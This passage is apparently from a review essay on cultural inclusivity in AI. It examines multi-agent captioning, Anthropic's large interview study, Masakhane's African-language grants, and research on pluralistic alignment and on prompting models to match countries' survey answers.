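Four of the paper's authors have built a system that seems to put its ideas into practice. In *The Power of Many*, Bai, Borah and colleagues (2024) instructed three AI agents to discuss a photograph as curious people from China, India and Romania. A fourth agent supplied questions, and a fifth combined their summaries into a caption. All five ran on copies of the same model, LLaVA-1.5.

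The captions contained an average of 26.01 distinct culture-related words, compared with 14.55 when the model worked alone. But human judges found only 60.2% of them correct, compared with 64.56% for the single model and 94.5% for captions written by people. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that agents can repeat and amplify one another's errors. Their count of cultural words also favours longer captions, which the agents produced, and includes mentions of traditions that the photograph doesn't show.

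The system aims at AI "for" everyone, with mixed results. It does little to provide AI "with" everyone, because the participants from the three countries in its discussion are simulated, although nine real people from those countries wrote captions for comparison. Dong and Yakura's study gives a reason to doubt that simulated people can supply the variety that the argument from cultural evolution values. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of their 644 writers and asked for metaphors in each writer's place. Every simulated collection was less varied than every human one, and the most varied, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75.3% of the diversity of the metaphors by people who wrote without AI. The models wrote separately, so a discussion between agents might produce more variety, but it would start from a narrower range of ideas.

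For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

The number of countries makes the group sound more representative than it was. About half of the participants, some 40,000, were in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, and only about 2,000 were in sub-Saharan Africa. All of them already used Claude, so the study left out people with no internet access and those who had tried AI and given up. Using Claude as both interviewer and analyst could also have biased the results, although a smaller project could hardly have afforded so many human interviewers. Three researchers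 at Penn State criticized the approach on other grounds. One of them, Kelley Cotter, objects in Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* (2026) that Anthropic seems to misunderstand what qualitative research offers.

The interviews come closest to AI "with" everyone, but they don't meet the paper's definition, which concerns the data and annotations that go into a model. Anthropic writes that the answers inform how it builds Claude, and it plans further research on wellbeing and economic effects. But it gives participants no say in what it does next, so the company still makes the decisions, however many people it interviews. In a separate survey, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

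Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who work on African languages, goes much further. Mihalcea and colleagues mention it as an example of an open initiative that offers mentorship, and its African Languages Hub now also funds projects. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026) reports a January funding call open to non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions based in Africa. The call included money for testing how AI performs in everyday African settings, the kind of evaluation that Aarav's tool lacked.

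A second call, LINGUA Africa, followed in May, with grants of $50,000 to $250,000 plus computing credits. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications, 85% of them from Africa, for 26 awards. About 3% of applications succeeded, which suggests that more people are willing to do the work than there is money to fund.

These programmes largely meet the demands for AI "with" and "by" everyone, at least for Africa. It is too early to know how well the resulting tools will work for the people they are meant to serve. Control is also not entirely local. According to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026), the hub's partners in the second call are Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, and the credits are for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Microsoft thanks the other partners for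 helping to evaluate and select the projects, so the funders had some part in choosing them. This is the kind of philanthropic and corporate support recommended in the paper, but it leaves African researchers dependent on continued funding from a few American organizations.

Masakhane has also had to set the priorities that the paper leaves open. Two of its staff, Gwadabe and Taban, count nearly one billion speakers of roughly 50 major African languages in *From Data to Impact*, and more than 2,000 other languages with few digital resources. The January call covered 50 languages. Starting with the most widely spoken languages makes sense if the aim is to reduce harm, because it helps the most people soonest. The case for the smallest languages is stronger if the aim is to preserve variety, since their speakers may hold knowledge that nobody else has recorded.

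## Aligning models with populations that disagree

Better data on African languages would help a model learn more about the people who speak them, but it would not determine whose views the model should express when those people disagree with one another or with people elsewhere. Mihalcea and colleagues address this problem in a short passage on model design, where they distinguish knowledge bias from alignment bias and list several remedies.

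### Knowledge bias and alignment bias

Knowledge bias comes from the pretraining data, while alignment bias comes from the preferences that developers train into a model afterwards. If a user asks what guests should bring to a wedding in Tajikistan, and the pretraining text contained almost nothing about Tajik weddings, the model will probably invent a custom or describe one from another country. This is knowledge bias, and the remedy is to supply the missing facts. Now suppose a user in India asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents. The model may have plenty of information about how much weight many Indian families give to caring for parents, and still recommend the job because the people who rated its answers liked that kind of advice. This is alignment bias, and more text about Indian families might not fix it. The developers would have to change the preferences they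 train on.

Asking a model to predict a group's opinions, instead of asking it for an opinion, can help show whether it lacks knowledge of the group's views or has that knowledge and doesn't use it. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models could sometimes describe a group's spread of opinion accurately but failed to reproduce it when they answered as members of the group. In those cases, the models had the knowledge but didn't use it. A model that also predicts the group's opinions wrongly probably lacks the knowledge.

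For knowledge bias, the paper recommends training on culture-specific data and careful prompting. Prompting is an odd fit for this problem because it can only draw out what a model already knows or add a few facts that pretraining left out. It seems better suited to models that have the knowledge but don't use it by default.

### Training on survey answers and preferences

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small specialized dataset, can take very little time and computing power. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik-11B for the five demographic groups whose answers about the importance of God it matched worst. They used fewer than 1,200 examples, taken from the groups' answers to other survey questions, and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. But the training also moved much of the error from one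 population to another. The model's worst results had been for elderly Americans and were now for elderly Chinese people.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *PLURAL*. They took 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 examples. They then trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries to make the preferred replies more likely. They tested the models with a different set of cultural measures, drawn from surveys of middle managers.

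Training reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, too little to distinguish from chance. Judges in India, Brazil and Japan picked the trained model's reply as more typical of their country about two-thirds of the time, though the Brazilian result was not reliable on its own. However, the five trained models were still much alike and kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries. A different training method kept 30%, so the data can't be the only reason for the loss.

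Mihalcea and colleagues also ask how developers could gather preference data across cultures. Existing collections have large gaps. PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, covers 75 countries, but more than 40% of its participants come from the United States and Britain. Another collection, Community Alignment, covers only five countries.

Recruiting more widely would not be enough, because people prefer one answer to another for many reasons besides their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons that PRISM participants gave in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with an answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Developers could collect such ratings in many countries and still learn more about which answers people find helpful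 than about their values.

Yao and her co-authors therefore asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values behind their answers to concrete situations. A person's replies to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a problem for PLURAL, whose examples all start from questionnaire answers. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model sorted the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories. Any sorting errors would probably pull the result toward 50%.

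### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Even perfect preference data would leave developers with the problem of combining preferences that conflict. Mihalcea and colleagues refer readers to pluralistic alignment, for which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it but no proof, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add limits, for example for safety.
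- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do.

The third form has a simple formula. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a population *g*, the aim is

P_model(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ P_people(*y* | *x*, *g*).

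Each form needs its own test. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may change its answer when someone names a country and still misrepresent that country. The forms can also conflict, because an adviser should often lay out several views in one reply, while a simulated survey respondent should pick one.

Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that ordinary alignment training works against the distributional form. They compared models' survey answers with people's, before and after the training. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 is a perfect match, and the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The trained models concentrated their answers on fewer options. So alignment can make a model less like both populations, rather than moving it toward one of them. These models are now old, and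 the researchers called for larger tests.

An earlier system for Overton pluralism combined several community-specific models and used another model to summarize their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives.

Mihalcea and colleagues do not choose among the three forms, but the choice can matter a lot. One question in the World Values Survey is whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of New Zealanders answered "never", compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always".

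An Overton-pluralistic model would need a list of reasonable answers. If support from a large part of some population is enough to make an answer reasonable, "sometimes" belongs on the list, and the model would present wife-beating as a matter on which reasonable people differ. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this kind of false balance. Developers could exclude the answer on grounds of safety or rights, but then their own judgement would determine the result. The model could still present a range of views on related questions, such as when relatives should step in.

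A steerable model told to respond as a person from Tajikistan would probably answer "sometimes", which matches the majority but leaves out the 23% who said "never". Sorensen and colleagues recognize that such broad categories risk stereotyping people.

Asked whether a husband may hit his wife, a distributionally pluralistic model would say "never" in about 23 of every 100 replies if set to Tajikistan, and in about 91 if set to New Zealand. That would be useful to a researcher testing a questionnaire, but it would be a terrible way to answer a woman who asks whether her husband may hit her. The reply would depend on chance, and with the model set to Tajikistan it would usually not be "never".

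A charity planning a campaign against domestic violence in Tajikistan needs to know about the 23%. If a model assumes that nearly everyone there already says "never", correcting that assumption would help the campaign, but making the model share the majority's view would not help and could harm the women the campaign is for. Developers can therefore fully correct a model's knowledge of a population without giving it that population's values.

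### The human rights objection

Zhou and her co-authors argue that making models less WEIRD may make them more likely to give answers that violate human rights. They gave five models World Values Survey questions and ranked countries by how closely each model's answers matched those of people there. They compared these rankings with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD measures using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

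The researchers used three language models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, to check every answer against each article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An answer counted as a violation if at least two models flagged it as violating the same article. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and consulted an expert when they disagreed. The models' verdicts matched the final human verdicts 91% of the time. The researchers also repeated the assessment with three regional charters.

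| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five WEIRD correlations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Violations, Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Violations, Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Violations, Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| Violations, African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

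Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. These figures match only the comparison with GPT-4, measured in percentage points. Qwen's violation rate is 2.1 points higher than GPT-4's, and BLOOM's is 3.7 points higher. Qwen's rate is almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, which the researchers identify as the most WEIRD model. Llama-3 is much more WEIRD than Qwen but has a higher violation rate.

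GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 have almost the same average correlation, but their violation rates differ by up to 2.8 points. That is more than the 1.7-point difference between GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, so something other than WEIRDness must affect the rates. Age and training are likely factors. GPT-4 is newer than GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, and more safety training would probably lower a model's violation rate however WEIRD it was.

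The measure of violations is also rough. The survey topics the researchers list add up to 279 items, so if each item counts once, the gap between BLOOM and GPT-4 is only about ten answers. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM helped judge their own answers. Some of the answers counted as violations only describe the world. For example, the assessors flagged the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, although a person can report this and still deplore it.

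One reply to the objection is that human rights are not exclusively Western. The three regional charters share the Universal Declaration's commitment to dignity, equality and basic freedoms, so developers could make a model less Western and still hold it to these principles. BLOOM's lower violation rate than GPT-3.5 under all three charters gives this some support.

But the charters can't settle every disagreement. The African charter puts more weight on collective rights, and the Southeast Asian and Arab ones on state sovereignty and local values. Governments adopted the charters, and their citizens may not agree with them. None of the three covers Tajikistan. People can also accept the same principle and apply it differently. For example, the two researchers who checked answers by hand disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal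 preference.

Zhou and colleagues' numbers are therefore weak evidence that less WEIRD models are worse for human rights, but the conflict they describe is real. PLURAL includes replies that defend bribery or giving men more right to jobs than women, where a survey respondent held that view. Models trained on it changed little on gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that existing safety training limited the change. They leave open whether a closer match would have been faithful representation or harmful bias. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written principles, but expect this to only partly resolve the conflict. Someone would still have to choose the principles and decide which local values they override.

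### How well steering works in 2026

Recent tests show that models can move toward a named country's answers, but by how much depends on the wording. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 countries in seven languages, with Canada represented only by its French speakers. They measured improvement as

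improvement = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*),

where *B* is the model's answer to the plain English question, *R* its answer to the reworded one, *H* the spread of people's real answers, and *d* a distance from 0 to 1. A positive result means the new wording brought the model closer to people's answers.

| Wording | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
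| Local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three wordings that named a country. GPT-5.4 started at a distance of about 0.34, and asking for a prediction reduced that by roughly a fifth. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because each model gave a single answer to questions that divided people. If 60% of a country say yes and 40% say no, even the best single answer leaves a distance of 0.4. Gemini's top score covers fewer questions because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

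The improvements were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models' default answers needed less correction. Models did best on religion and worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 overestimated institutional trust in India and missed its high level in China. The models seem to have the relevant knowledge about religion but need prompting to use it, and they may lack such knowledge about trust. Regional models did not solve the problem. On predictions for three Arabic-speaking countries, the Arabic model Jais moved away from people's real answers, while all four general models moved closer.

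The gains look larger in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), by Eren, Michalak and colleagues. They tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on the ten questions behind the cultural map. Starting each question with "You are a citizen of [country]" cut the average distance between a model's answers and that country's position on the map from 2.22 to 0.97 for Llama 3.3, and from 3.15 to 1.78 for the larger of two OpenAI models. The researchers then used software that repeatedly rewrites an instruction and keeps the version that brings answers closest to the survey. They tested the resulting instructions on countries the software had not used. The best version of this method beat the simple prompt for four of the five models, with average distances between 0.82 and 1.50, but did worse for Llama 3.3.

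The two studies don't contradict each other. On the map, a model only has to match a country's average position, while Wedgwood and colleagues compare its answers with the spread of opinion on each question. The map also covers God, the topic on which models adapt most easily. Eren and her co-authors worked only in English, and they warn that a shorter distance on the map doesn't guarantee that a model will behave suitably in conversations or other tasks. A model that perfectly predicted the Tajik answers about wife-beating would score well, but Wedgwood and colleagues note that a close match with survey answers is not moral correctness.

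### People are not just their countries

All these methods aim to match models to countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored how closely the models' answers matched each person's, and looked at 15 social factors, including education, income and religion. The models matched richer and more educated people better, and Protestants better than Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians. A model that fits a country's average fairly well could therefore still be a poor match for its poorer citizens.

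Country still mattered a great deal. The gap between Sweden, which the models matched best, and Bulgaria, which they matched worst, was larger than the gap between groups on any single social factor. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the differences in people's scores, depending on the model, which was about as much as all 15 social factors together, or more. The differences between countries also remained after the researchers adjusted for each population's social make-up. On a narrower set of questions about personal values, however, country explained much less for most of the models. Country averages are therefore more informative for some subjects than for others. The study covers mostly European countries, so the balance between country and social factors may be different elsewhere.

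Yao and colleagues found something similar in Asia, where demographic groups within a culture differed nearly as much as cultures differed from each other (0.306 and 0.354 on the same scale). When they had language models simulate members of these cultures, the simulated people varied less than the real ones. Using models in place of missing respondents could therefore hide the minorities that better data should reveal.

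Mihalcea and colleagues note that people often belong to more than one culture. A woman who moved from Tajikistan to New Zealand may share values with people in both countries and disagree with most people in either. A model that infers her values from her location or her first language may get them wrong either way. She could tell the model her values instead, but if it follows each user's preferences, her husband could also steer it toward his own views when he asks for advice.
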